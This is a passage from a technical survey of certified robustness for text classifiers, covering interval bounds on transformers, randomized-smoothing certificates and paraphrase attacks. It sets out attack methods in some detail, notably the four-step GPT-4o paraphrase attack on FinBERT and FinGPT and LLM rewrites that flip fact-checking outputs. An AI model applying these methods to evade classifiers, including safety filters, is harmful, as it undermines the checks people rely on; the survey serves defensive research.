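The networks that Jia and Huang and their colleagues certified were small even for 2019. BERT and most newer classifiers are transformers, which are harder to bound because of their attention layers. For each word, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one word by the keys of all the words to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention multiplies ranges by other ranges, first in the scores and again in the average, while an ordinary layer multiplies ranges only by fixed weights.

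The softmax rule in the table gives looser limits than necessary here because it bounds each weight separately. If two words have scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have a value of 1, the weighted average must be 1 because the weights add up to 1, but multiplying and adding the separate ranges gives 0.54 to 1.46. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) show in *Vertex-Softmax* how to find the tightest limits that the score ranges alone allow, by bounding the weighted average as a whole. In this example, their method would return exactly 1. They tested it on image classifiers, not on text.

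Many methods for transformers limit each number above and below by weighted sums of the inputs instead of constants. This removes some of the slack. When a layer subtracts t from t, for example, the linear limits cancel and give 0. Products still need an approximation. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x and y are both upper limits on xy. At x = 1 and y = 0, the limit x gives 1, while the limit y gives the correct value, 0. At x = 0 and y = 1, only the limit x is correct.

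A method from 2020 always uses the first kind of limit. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead use the blend (1 − α)x + αy, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. They choose a separate α for each product and adjust it by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. They tested ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. In each test, they let the embedding of a single word move anywhere within a radius ε and searched for the largest ε the program could certify.

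With one layer, the new method did about as well as the old one. With six layers, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, but on one dataset it took an average of 974 seconds per test instead of 11. Liu and colleagues say that transformer verification is still "at a very early stage" and concede that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. The tests changed one word at a time, whereas Jia and colleagues let all the words change together.

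Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Finding the head's exact worst case is NP-hard, even for two words, if the query and a key can vary within boxes, but it is easy if each word comes from an explicit list of substitutes.

For a fixed query, let s be each word's score and h its value in the direction of interest. The head's output is the sum of exp(s)·h divided by the sum of exp(s). It exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of exp(s)·(h − λ) is positive. Each term depends on only one word, so for a given λ the program can choose the best substitute for each word separately. It adjusts λ until the sum of these best terms is zero, and repeats the process for every allowed word at the query's position. For the eight-word review,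 the program computes fewer than 600 scores instead of checking 43,046,721 texts.

This shortcut works only in the first layer. In later layers, the numbers at each position depend on all the words in the text, so they no longer come from a short list. A verifier has to enclose them in a box or some other region, which is the hard case again.

Ataei also finds that any method that bounds one operation at a time loses precision, because it adds up the operations' worst cases even though no single input may produce them all. In one step of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, this overstates by a factor of 767 the part of the change that grows with the square of the perturbation. Within a single layer, no choice of linear limits removes this loss, so tuning α can help only up to a point.

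Ataei's method bounds a whole attention head at once and was typically four to twenty times tighter than linear limits on GPT-2. When every input to a head could move by 0.1% of its length, the method overstated the worst case by a median of 0.9% of the range over which the output could move. When inputs could move by 2%, the median rose to 21%. Replacing a word probably changes its embedding by far more than that. GPT-2 small also has 144 heads in 12 layers, and bounding each head separately does not certify a whole classifier.

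*Beyond Red-Teaming*, a 2026 paper on classifiers that screen messages to and from chatbots, takes a similarly pessimistic view of bounds for transformers.

According to *Beyond Red-Teaming*, the approximation errors build up across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative. None of these 2026 results gives a certified accuracy for a transformer over complete synonym lists, comparable to the CNN's 74.2%. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) obtained such figures for BERT in *SAFER* by combining the outputs on many randomly substituted copies of a text and deriving a statistical guarantee for the combined classifier.

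### What the certificate covers for one review

Suppose a CNN, trained on the bound, labels "This is a good film that never drags" as positive, and the lower limit of its score is 0.4. If each of the eight words has eight substitutes, the output is positive for all 43,046,721 versions of the sentence, including those in which every word changes. At the speed Jia and colleagues report, the proof takes about five milliseconds.

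For a new review whose correct label is unknown, the same calculation proves only that the allowed word substitutions don't change the output. The output can be certified even if the classifier wrongly labels the review as negative.

In use, the classifier may also receive the reworded text without the original. The program can then certify the substitutes of the reworded text, but these might not include the original words. For example, "good" can be among the eight nearest neighbours of a rarer word even if that word is not among the eight nearest neighbours of "good". If "good" replaces the rarer word in a review, a certificate for the reworded review may therefore not cover the original.

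A sentence with a different structure needs its own certificate. An engineer who thinks of "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish" can run the classifier on it and compute a second certificate for its substitutes. That extends the guarantee to word-for-word variants of one more sentence, but engineers can only certify sentences they have thought of.

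## Certificates from random deletion, masking and substitution

Interval methods compute bounds layer by layer, and on large transformers these bounds become too loose to prove anything. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using only the classifier's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common prediction. The certificate applies to this combined prediction.

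The damage may delete, mask or replace words at random. If two texts differ in only a few words, their damaged copies are often identical, so the classifier has to give those copies the same label.

### How far the vote can move

Suppose the program deletes each word independently with probability p. Let P(x) be the probability that the classifier labels a random copy of x as positive, and let x′ be x with r of its words replaced. Now apply the same random pattern of deletions to both texts. With probability p^r the pattern removes all r changed words, which leaves two identical copies with the same label. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so

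|P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ 1 − p^r

With two classes, the vote on x′ is still positive if P(x) − (1 − p^r) is above one half. If p = 0.9 and P(x) = 0.9, p^r must be above 0.6. Since 0.9⁴ is 0.656 and 0.9⁵ is 0.590, the certificate covers four substitutions. The substitutions can be at any positions and use any words, because the argument does not depend on what the words are.

The same reasoning handles changes of length. If someone adds r words to x, random deletion removes all of them with probability p^r, leaving an ordinary random copy of x. P(x′) is therefore at least p^r · P(x), which stays above one half for up to five added words. A similar calculation allows 15 removals. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) prove in *CERT-ED* that substitutions are the worst case when an attacker can mix all three kinds of edit. The radius for unrestricted edits is therefore four.

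Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited number of edits r, because p^r must be above one half, where p is the probability of deleting each word. The limit is six edits at p = 0.9 and 13 at p = 0.95. A higher p raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with. At p = 0.9, a 230-word review keeps 23 words on average, and the eight-word review "This is a good film that never drags" loses all its words in 43% of copies.

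### The price of sampling

A 230-word review has about 10⁶⁹ possible deletion patterns, so nobody can compute P(x) exactly. The program estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. If 3,600 of 4,000 copies are positive, the 95% limit is about 0.89 and the radius is still four. If 90 of 100 copies are positive, the limit is about 0.84 and the radius drops to three.

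Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran the classifier on 1,000 randomly altered copies of each text to pick the class and on another 4,000 to compute the radius, whereas interval bounds take a single pass through the network. Each certificate in their experiments has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Ordinary predictions need many copies too, because the certificate holds only for the class chosen by a vote across copies.

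The extra work also slows attackers down, which can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Huang, Marchant and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On one set of news articles, every attack with CLARE, which can insert and merge words, ran out of time. The smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack was therefore 93.2%, the same as on unaltered articles.

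### Random synonyms and random masks

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces each word with one chosen at random from a list of up to 100 related words. Its certificate covers any combination of substitutions from a synonym table, even if every word changes.

The proof depends on how much the lists overlap. For each word, let q be the smallest share of its list that also appears in a synonym's list. The product of q over all the words in the text replaces p^r. If q is 0.98 for all eight words of a review, the product is 0.85, so a class's share of the votes can change by at most 15 percentage points, and a class with just over 65% of the votes gets a certificate. With 200 such words, the product is 0.02 and no certificate is possible.

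Long reviews can still get certificates because many words share the same list. SAFER builds its lists from chains of synonyms, like the chain that leads from "good" to "bad". If a chain connects no more than 100 words, each of them gets the whole group as its list, and q is 1. Swapping one word in the group for another then doesn't change the vote, as if they all had the same embedding, so only words in larger groups lower the product.

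SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB film reviews with a convolutional network, while the interval-bound method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74% in the same comparison. With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35%. An ordinary BERT classifier got 91% of unaltered reviews right but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. SAFER certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews.

Certified accuracy drops considerably when the lists are too short or too long. With the convolutional network, lists of 20 words gave 65.58% certified accuracy on IMDB because they overlapped too little. Lists of 1,000 words gave 65.13% because the classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54%.

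An attacker doesn't have to use the defender's synonym table, so Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, do without one. Their method, RanMASK, replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask marker. It aims to certify every text of the same length that differs from the original in at most d words, including misspellings.

On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, RanMASK with 90% of words masked had a median radius of five words and an accuracy of 91.1%. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, the best median radius was two words. This required masking 70% to 80% of words, which lowered accuracy from 92.4% to between 81% and 83%. With 90% masked, accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a text often depends on a few words, which heavy masking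 usually hides.

These radii rest on an approximation that can produce false certificates. Let Δ be the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed position. Under the simple bound, the correct class can lose at most Δ of the votes. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the share of the affected copies that the classifier originally labelled correctly. Multiplying by β is valid because the correct class can lose votes only from copies that were originally labelled correctly.

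But β depends on which words change. Zeng and colleagues estimated β for randomly chosen positions, found it close to the share of correct labels among all copies, and used that share in place of β. An attacker, however, can choose the positions where β is highest.

In an invented example, the program keeps three of the eight words in "This is a good film that never drags". There are 56 possible copies, and "good" appears in 21 of them. The classifier labels all 21 as positive, along with 26 of the other 35, so 84% of copies are positive. Changing one word affects 37.5% of copies. The approximate formula gives 0.84 − 0.84 × 0.375 = 0.52, which is above one half, so the review gets a certificate for any one-word change. But if "bad" replaces "good" and all 21 affected copies become negative, only 26 of the 56 copies (46%) are still positive, and the vote flips despite the certificate.

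Setting β to 1 is safe for every choice of positions. In the example, this gives 0.46, so the text correctly gets no certificate. For a 40-word text with 90% masking and 90% of votes for the top class, the same setting lowers the radius from five words to four. *MaskPure* (2024), which also uses random masks, keeps the approximation and reports a median radius of two words on AG-News.

### Texts that change length

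The SAFER and RanMASK certificates do not apply if even one word is inserted into the text. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adds certificates for reordering, insertion and deletion, each with its own kind of random noise and its own radius.

| Change | Random damage | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swaps that favour closer synonyms | Sum of the substitutes' ranks in their lists |
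| Reordering | Shuffling within groups of words | Total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffling the text and adding noise to embeddings | Places moved, and distance between the new embeddings and those they displace |
| Deletion | Shuffling the text and blanking out words | Places moved, and number of words removed |

For example, a substitution radius of 200 lets every word in a 50-word text change to any of its four closest synonyms.

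With BERT on film reviews and the lowest noise setting, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 89.6% for substitution, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 91.52%. They do not state a radius for these figures, but in separate plots certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. Each certificate required 100,000 copies.

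Huang, Marchant and colleagues say that Text-CRS guarantees nothing under edit distance for texts of more than two words. The method's definitions suggest why. Inserting a word at the front of a text with n positions counts as moving that word to the end and every other word by one place, a total of 2(n − 1) places, but the reordering radius can't exceed n. With eight positions, the insertion needs a radius of 14, and the maximum is eight. The certificate may cover an insertion near the end, but it can't cover one-word insertions at every position.

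CERT-ED does cover them. It extends RS-Del, a 2023 method for malware detectors with two classes, to text classifiers with any number of classes. Using random deletion, it certifies every text within r word insertions, deletions and substitutions of the original. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and compared three deletion rates. These are the results they highlight:

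| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News topics | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

The medians for spam and unreliable news are the highest possible at the 90% deletion rate used there, so the votes on most of these texts must have been nearly unanimous. Film reviews are about as long as the spam messages, but their median is only two. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas detecting fake news usually depends on features throughout the text.

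A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others. At 90%, a ten-word text keeps one word on average and a 400-word text keeps 40. *AdaptDel* makes the rate depend on length. This complicates the proof because x and x′ may have different deletion rates, so the same damaged copy can be more likely to come from one than from the other. The proof uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then assumes the least favourable classifier consistent with the vote on x, accounting for how the two rates change the probability of each number of surviving words.

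The certified set is still an edit-distance ball. According to *AdaptDel*, the median number of texts in it is up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit adds roughly six or seven orders of magnitude to the number of texts, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only four or five more word edits.

### Filters for meaning

Some of these methods include a condition on meaning. The theorem of Zeng and colleagues applies only to texts x′ that pass a similarity test, but the proof does not depend on that condition. A sound certificate for one replaced word therefore also covers texts whose meaning has changed, such as "This is a bad film that never drags".

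Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a similarity filter in the calculation itself. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program masks some of these words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and other sources.
3. A second model computes an embedding for each copy. The program groups copies with similar embeddings and discards all but the largest group.
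4. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies, and the program computes a radius from the votes.

CluCERT had an average radius of 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG-News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK applied to the same shortened texts. CluCERT also generated its copies about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill the gaps.

The filter removes random copies that are far from the main group, but it does not restrict the texts an attacker may submit. The stated guarantee still covers every text that differs from the shortened original in at most d words, whatever those words mean. A whole-sentence paraphrase that changes more than d words gets no guarantee, however close its embedding is to the original's.

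Even the guarantee for d words has gaps. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word of the full text could alter which words the language model keeps. The proof also assumes that masking a changed word removes the difference between the two texts, but replacing the mask with a synonym of the hidden word can restore it, for example if "good" becomes "decent" in one text and "bad" becomes "poor" in the other.

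The proof also doesn't cover CluCERT's filter. It bounds the change in the vote over all copies, but CluCERT uses the vote within the largest group, and a reworded text may have a different largest group. Wang, Jin and colleagues show that the filter increases the radius if it increases the winning margin, but this doesn't bound the filtered vote on the reworded text. They also use an approximation like RanMASK's. CluCERT's radii are therefore better read as estimates than as proven bounds.

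### Character edits without sampling

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides a certificate for edit distance without using random copies. It limits how much the classifier's margin can change with each character inserted, deleted or replaced. If the limit is G, the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a limit of 1, a review with a margin of 2.5 is safe from any two character edits.

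The method, LipsLev, finds G by multiplying limits for the separate layers. These limits, called Lipschitz constants, depend on a way to measure distance between the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, which may differ in length. LipsLev uses a version of edit distance in which inserting or removing an item adds the item's size to the distance, and replacing an item adds the size of the difference between the old and new items. During training, the program divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, so that G is at most 1.

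In its best setting on AG-News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts for one character edit and 13.93% for two. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts was 74.80%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, and found a true robust accuracy of 62.07%. So about 23% of all texts were robust to one edit but LipsLev did not certify them. However, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive search, and it has no sampling error.

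On film reviews, the best results were 31.37% for one edit and 6.80% for two, from classifiers trained in different settings. All the tests used small convolutional networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general, and that splitting text into tokens adds another difficulty.

### Eight edits and one edit

We can compare the sets by checking when they contain each of two rewrites of "This is a good film that never drags", one that reverses the human label and one that keeps it.

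| Method | Certified set | Contains "This is a bad film that never drags" | Contains "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any mix of listed synonyms | If "bad" is listed for "good" | Only if every word is listed for the one it replaces |
| RanMASK | Up to d replaced words | From d = 1 | From d = 8 |
| Text-CRS, substitution only | Listed synonyms, up to a total rank | If "bad" is listed and its rank is within the limit | Only if every word is listed and the total rank is within the limit |
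| CERT-ED, AdaptDel | Up to r word edits | From r = 1 | From r = 8 |
| CluCERT | Up to d replaced words in a shortened text | From d = 1, if shortening changes nothing else | Depends on which words each shortened text keeps |
| LipsLev | Up to k character edits | From k = 3 | At k = 12 at the earliest, since it is 12 characters longer |

CERT-ED cannot certify a radius of eight at a deletion rate of 90%. It can at 95%, but the certificate is useless for an eight-word review. Deletion removes all eight words in 66% of copies, so the classifier's label for an empty text always wins the vote.

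Changing one word in a 231-word film review is less likely to reverse the label, so a certificate with a radius of two may well contain few harmful changes. But if that review includes the sentence "This is a good film that never drags", replacing it with the "Well-made" version still takes eight edits, so the median certificate for film reviews doesn't cover rewording even this one short sentence.

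## Whole-sentence paraphrases that change a classifier's output

"Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish" is outside most of the sets described so far, but many sentiment classifiers would probably label it positive. Researchers measure how often classifiers misclassify such rewrites by generating paraphrases of labelled sentences and comparing the outputs.

### How programs generate paraphrases

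An early method by Iyyer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form, for example with a subordinate clause at the front. Another, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), searched for replacement rules, such as changing "What is" to "What's", that keep the meaning but change the classifier's output on many texts. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) combined sentence paraphrases with word swaps. This was much more effective than word swaps alone, especially when the attack could swap only a few words.

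Most later work on defences still focused on single words. *TextShield* (2023) presents one such defence and justifies this focus by calling word-level attacks the most common and effective kind.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrase generator specifically to fool a sentiment classifier. The generator's reward grows with the drop in the classifier's probability for the correct label, up to a cap. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of "positive" from 92% to 30%, for instance, the reward depends on the difference of 0.62. The reward is zero if any of these conditions holds:

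- A second model gives at least a 20% probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The embeddings of the two sentences have a cosine similarity below 0.8.
- A language model gives less than a 50% probability that the paraphrase is acceptable English.
- The lengths differ by more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase starts or ends with a contrasting phrase such as "however", and the original does not.

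Roth and colleagues added the last condition because the generator could otherwise soften a sentence by attaching "nonetheless" to it. They had the trained generator write 48 paraphrases of each sentence and counted the attack as successful if at least one met the conditions and changed the classifier's output. The attack succeeded much more often than it had with the same generator before this training.

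These conditions stand in for human judgement, and they can miss changes of label. "The company reported its operating profit" does not contradict "The company reported a higher operating profit", but the first sentence is neutral and the second is positive. This matters because one of the experiment's two datasets has a neutral class.

Large language models can now paraphrase well without special training. *perturber* (2026), a service that produces altered versions of texts, uses them to change the vocabulary, simplify a text, restate it with negations, or shift it into a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register. Restating with negations might turn "This is a good film that never drags" into "This is not a bad film, and at no point does it drag." The new sentence contains "bad", but most readers would still call it positive.

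### GPT-4o against two financial classifiers

Some hedge funds use sentiment classifiers to turn financial news into trading signals. The simplest methods count positive and negative words from a list, so a writer can avoid a negative score by leaving out the listed negative words. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), rewrites by GPT-3 fooled such methods on close to 99% of the negative sentences in Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative.

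In *Battle of Transformers*, Can Türetken and Leippold (2024) attacked two classifiers that also use context. FinBERT is a version of BERT trained on financial text, and FinGPT is a generative language model adapted to several financial tasks. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published the study in 2026. The description of the method and the figures below come from *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen's review of the journal article.

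The attack has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with the aim of keeping its meaning and facts.
2. A program measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once according to GPT-4o and once according to the classifier's own embeddings. It divides the first similarity by the second.
3. The program keeps the three paraphrases with the highest ratios.
4. GPT-4o checks that a paraphrase has the same sentiment as the original before the attack accepts it.

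In an invented example, one paraphrase has a similarity of 0.96 according to GPT-4o and 0.94 according to the classifier, so its ratio is 1.02. Another has similarities of 0.92 and 0.61, so its ratio is 1.51. The attack ranks the second higher because GPT-4o scores it as nearly the same as the original sentence, while the classifier represents it very differently.

A high ratio does not guarantee that the classifier's output will change, since the embedding may move far without getting closer to another class. But an attacker who uses the ratio doesn't need to know the correct labels, as Can Türetken (2024) points out in *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, the master's thesis behind the article.

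The attacker needs the classifier's embeddings, so Can Türetken and Leippold describe the attack as white-box, meaning that it uses the model's internals. The review calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. An attacker who could see only the output labels could not compute the ratio, but could still ask GPT-4o for many paraphrases and test each one on the classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original PhraseBank sentences | Accuracy on paraphrases | Flips on PhraseBank | Flips on Twitter Financial News Sentiment | Flips on SEntFiN |
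|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 22% | low forties | low forties |

FinBERT was trained on PhraseBank, so it had already learned to classify most of the original sentences correctly before paraphrasing lowered its accuracy to 71.0%. Flip rates were higher on the other two collections, which contain tweets and news it was not trained on. Accuracy falls by less than the flip rate because a flip lowers accuracy only if the original output was correct.

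FinBERT's 71.0% accuracy on the paraphrases is probably only about ten points higher than a program would get by always answering "neutral". Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, also measured 97.2% for FinBERT on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences that all annotators labelled the same way, so Can Türetken and Leippold probably used this subset too. About 61% of its sentences are neutral.

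Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari reran the attack for their geometric analysis. With 25 paraphrases per sentence, they found flips for about 31% of PhraseBank sentences, close to the original 30%.

### Which rewordings changed the output

In the review's opening example, a FinBERT-style classifier can label "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" positive and the paraphrase "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" neutral. The paraphrase omits the 10 percent figure, but a reader can calculate it from the two amounts.

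Turning one into the other takes four word edits: one substitution, two deletions and one insertion. A synonym certificate doesn't cover the paraphrase because its length is different. An edit certificate with a radius of two words, the median CERT-ED achieved on news topics and film reviews, doesn't cover it either.

According to Can Türetken and Leippold, three kinds of wording often flip a classifier's output. The first is a comparison of numbers without a word such as "rose" or "fell". A paraphrase might put the earlier figure first, or say that profit "reached" an amount rather than "rose to" it. The numbers still show an increase, but the classifiers depend heavily on the verb.

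FinBERT correctly classifies a sentence saying that a company "narrowed its net loss" as positive, but its output can change to negative if the sentence says that the loss "fell" or "dropped" instead. The model seems to have learned that "fell" usually accompanies bad news without learning that a falling loss is good news.

Third, a trigger word can outweigh its context. A forecast that sales will "fall between" two amounts is as neutral as a forecast that they will "be between" them, but FinBERT can label the "fall" version negative.

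Some of these flips need only a single substitution, such as "fall" for "be", so even the smallest set of word edits contains them. A synonym list would still omit this substitution, because "fall" can replace "be" in very few sentences. The set of one-word edits also includes edits that change the correct label, such as replacing "Net loss fell" with "Net profit fell".

The two classifiers also make different mistakes. FinGPT's outputs mostly change from positive to neutral. The attack turned 35% of its positive outputs on the Twitter collection and 36% on SEntFiN into neutral ones, while fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT's outputs change more often to the opposite class. tommijohnsen argues that this makes FinBERT's errors more costly for a trader who buys on good news and bets against a share on bad news, because a reversed output produces the wrong trade, while a neutral one only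 removes the signal.

An attacker has to get the paraphrase into the data the classifier reads. klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, considers this difficult because trading systems usually take text from Twitter or official news feeds. But companies write their own announcements and can choose the wording. Journalists also vary their wording without meaning to mislead, so some of the same errors could arise without an attacker.

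### Whether the paraphrases kept the human label

The accuracy of 71.0% is valid only if each paraphrase has the same human label as the original. The only check the review describes is GPT-4o's judgement of the sentiment of paraphrases it had written itself.

Some apparent errors might therefore be correct, because the paraphrase changed the label the sentence should have. If readers would relabel one paraphrase in twenty, and FinBERT's output matched the new label every time, its true accuracy would be 76.0%. This explanation is most plausible for paraphrases that compare two numbers without a directional word such as "rose", since readers may find the numbers alone less positive than an explicit mention of a rise. It is much less plausible for a falling loss, which is good news whichever verb describes it.

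Language models sometimes rate bad rewrites highly. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) inspected rewrites that a Llama model had rated as very similar to the originals. Many of the rewrites were much shorter and kept only fragments of the original text.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a study with human checks, also found large effects, but on a different task. The classifier judged whether a personal story was truthful or deceptive. People and the language model Llama 3.3 each rewrote stories to reverse its output. They had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's confidence after each one.

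A separate group of 349 people then judged whether the original stories and the rewrites followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites did about as well as the originals. The human rewrites did worse, and Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated ones, about 24% of the human rewrites. The test is fairly loose, because a rewrite can change many details and still fit a short summary.

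The attackers worked only on stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its accuracy on them started at 100%. It fell to 48% after the human rewrites and 46% after Llama's. Behind these similar figures are very different results:

| Attacker | Lies that the classifier then called true | True stories that it then called lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
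| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The classifier appears robust on about 96% of true stories when tested only with Llama's rewrites, but people could break it on more than half. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and here the choice of paraphraser changes that bound by almost fifty percentage points.

In this task, the correct label depends on whether the events happened, which readers can rarely tell from the text. A rewrite that describes the same events therefore keeps its label, however truthful or deceptive it sounds. This removes one reason to doubt that a changed output is an error, but it also means the classifier can rely only on style and detail, both of which a paraphrase can change.

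### Paraphrases that nobody selected

The attacks above search for paraphrases that cause errors. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) instead used small language models to paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews without trying to fool a classifier. Paraphrasing changed the classifier's output for between 11.5% and 17.7% of the reviews, depending on the paraphraser and the classifier.

But accuracy mostly rose. It rose in every case for a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets, so the flips that corrected an error must have outnumbered those that introduced one. According to the paper, this happened because the paraphrases removed unusual formatting and personal idioms, leaving shorter, more typical statements of opinion that suited a classifier trained on tweets.

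This classifier's flip count alone would therefore suggest that it is unstable, even though its average accuracy would suggest that paraphrasing is harmless. Neither figure shows whether a particular rewording of a particular review will change the output.

### Language models as classifiers

General-purpose language models can classify text from written instructions, without training on labelled examples for the task. Bisharat and Hean tested four small open models this way on the original PhraseBank sentences and found accuracies from 73.0% to 92.1%, with comparable results for Claude. tommijohnsen suggests that the strongest general models understand financial statements, whereas FinBERT only matches patterns, but gives no results for those models on the paraphrases.

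Sultana and colleagues asked two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, to identify false political statements. Rewrites guided by a language model changed the output on up to 65% of the false statements GPT-4o had caught, and on all of those Llama-3-70B had caught. An earlier attack that rewrote texts without such guidance succeeded on at most about 1%, so both models would have looked robust if tested with that attack alone.

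These results need some caution because a rewrite that makes a false statement vaguer can also make it less false. They are also out of date, since both models are from 2024 and current ones probably classify such texts better. But current models also write better paraphrases, and Sultana and colleagues expect their attacks to improve as the models that carry them out do.

### Training, ensembles and standard forms

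According to the review, Can Türetken and Leippold propose three defences: training the classifier on the paraphrases that fooled it, combining several different classifiers, or rewriting every input into a standard form before classifying it.

Training on paraphrases can correct recurring mistakes. If the training data include many sentences that use "fell" to describe shrinking losses, FinBERT can learn that such sentences are positive. Paraphrases unlike those in the training data are a harder problem. *TextShield* warns that adversarial training leaves classifiers vulnerable to attacks they have not seen.

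Paraphrase attacks can be hard to resist even when defenders know about them in advance. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition to detect machine-written text in which the entrants had the code that generated the attacks. Many simple attacks became easy to resist, but paraphrases and synonym swaps were still among the three hardest. The report suggests that to resist them, a detector must learn kinds of text quite different from ordinary machine output. Similarly, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found weak and inconsistent gains from training on paraphrases.

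Training against word swaps might help with paraphrases, for instance if "fell" is in the list of substitutes for "narrowed". It is less likely to help when a paraphrase drops the verb. Jia and colleagues mention paraphrasing as a reason to want robust classifiers, but they tested their certified networks only on word substitutions, so their 75% accuracy under attack is not an estimate of accuracy on paraphrases.

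None of this training gives a certificate for paraphrases, since a proof would need a rule that describes everything a paraphraser might write.

An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers, makes an attack harder if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel 10% of the paraphrases of a sentence, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of the paraphrases. An attacker who tries 25 paraphrases has a 93% chance of finding one that a single classifier mislabels, but only a 51% chance of finding one that the majority vote mislabels.

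Voting helps real classifiers less if they share weaknesses. Three classifiers that all associate "fell" with bad news will all mislabel a sentence reporting that a loss fell, so the vote will be wrong too. In *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text* (2025), an ensemble of detectors for machine-written text usually flipped less often than its individual members, but it still flipped sometimes.

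A majority vote has a certificate if most of its members have certificates for the same perturbation set and the same class. In an ensemble of three, two certified members are enough, because the third can't change the outcome. But if no member has a certificate for paraphrases, voting doesn't provide one.

Rewriting inputs into a standard form comes closer to a proof. Let g be the program that rewrites a text and f the classifier that labels the result, so the output for x is f(g(x)). If g turned every paraphrase of x into the same text, f would receive the same input each time and give the same output. Nothing would need to be proved about f, and the difficulty would be in proving that g(x′) = g(x) for every paraphrase x′.

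This proof is easy for some changes. A fixed table can replace each look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, with the ordinary letter. Every text that differs from the original only by characters in the table then becomes the same text, so the guarantee is exact. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tests attacks on financial news that use look-alike characters and text that human readers can't see, and the table would help against some of them.

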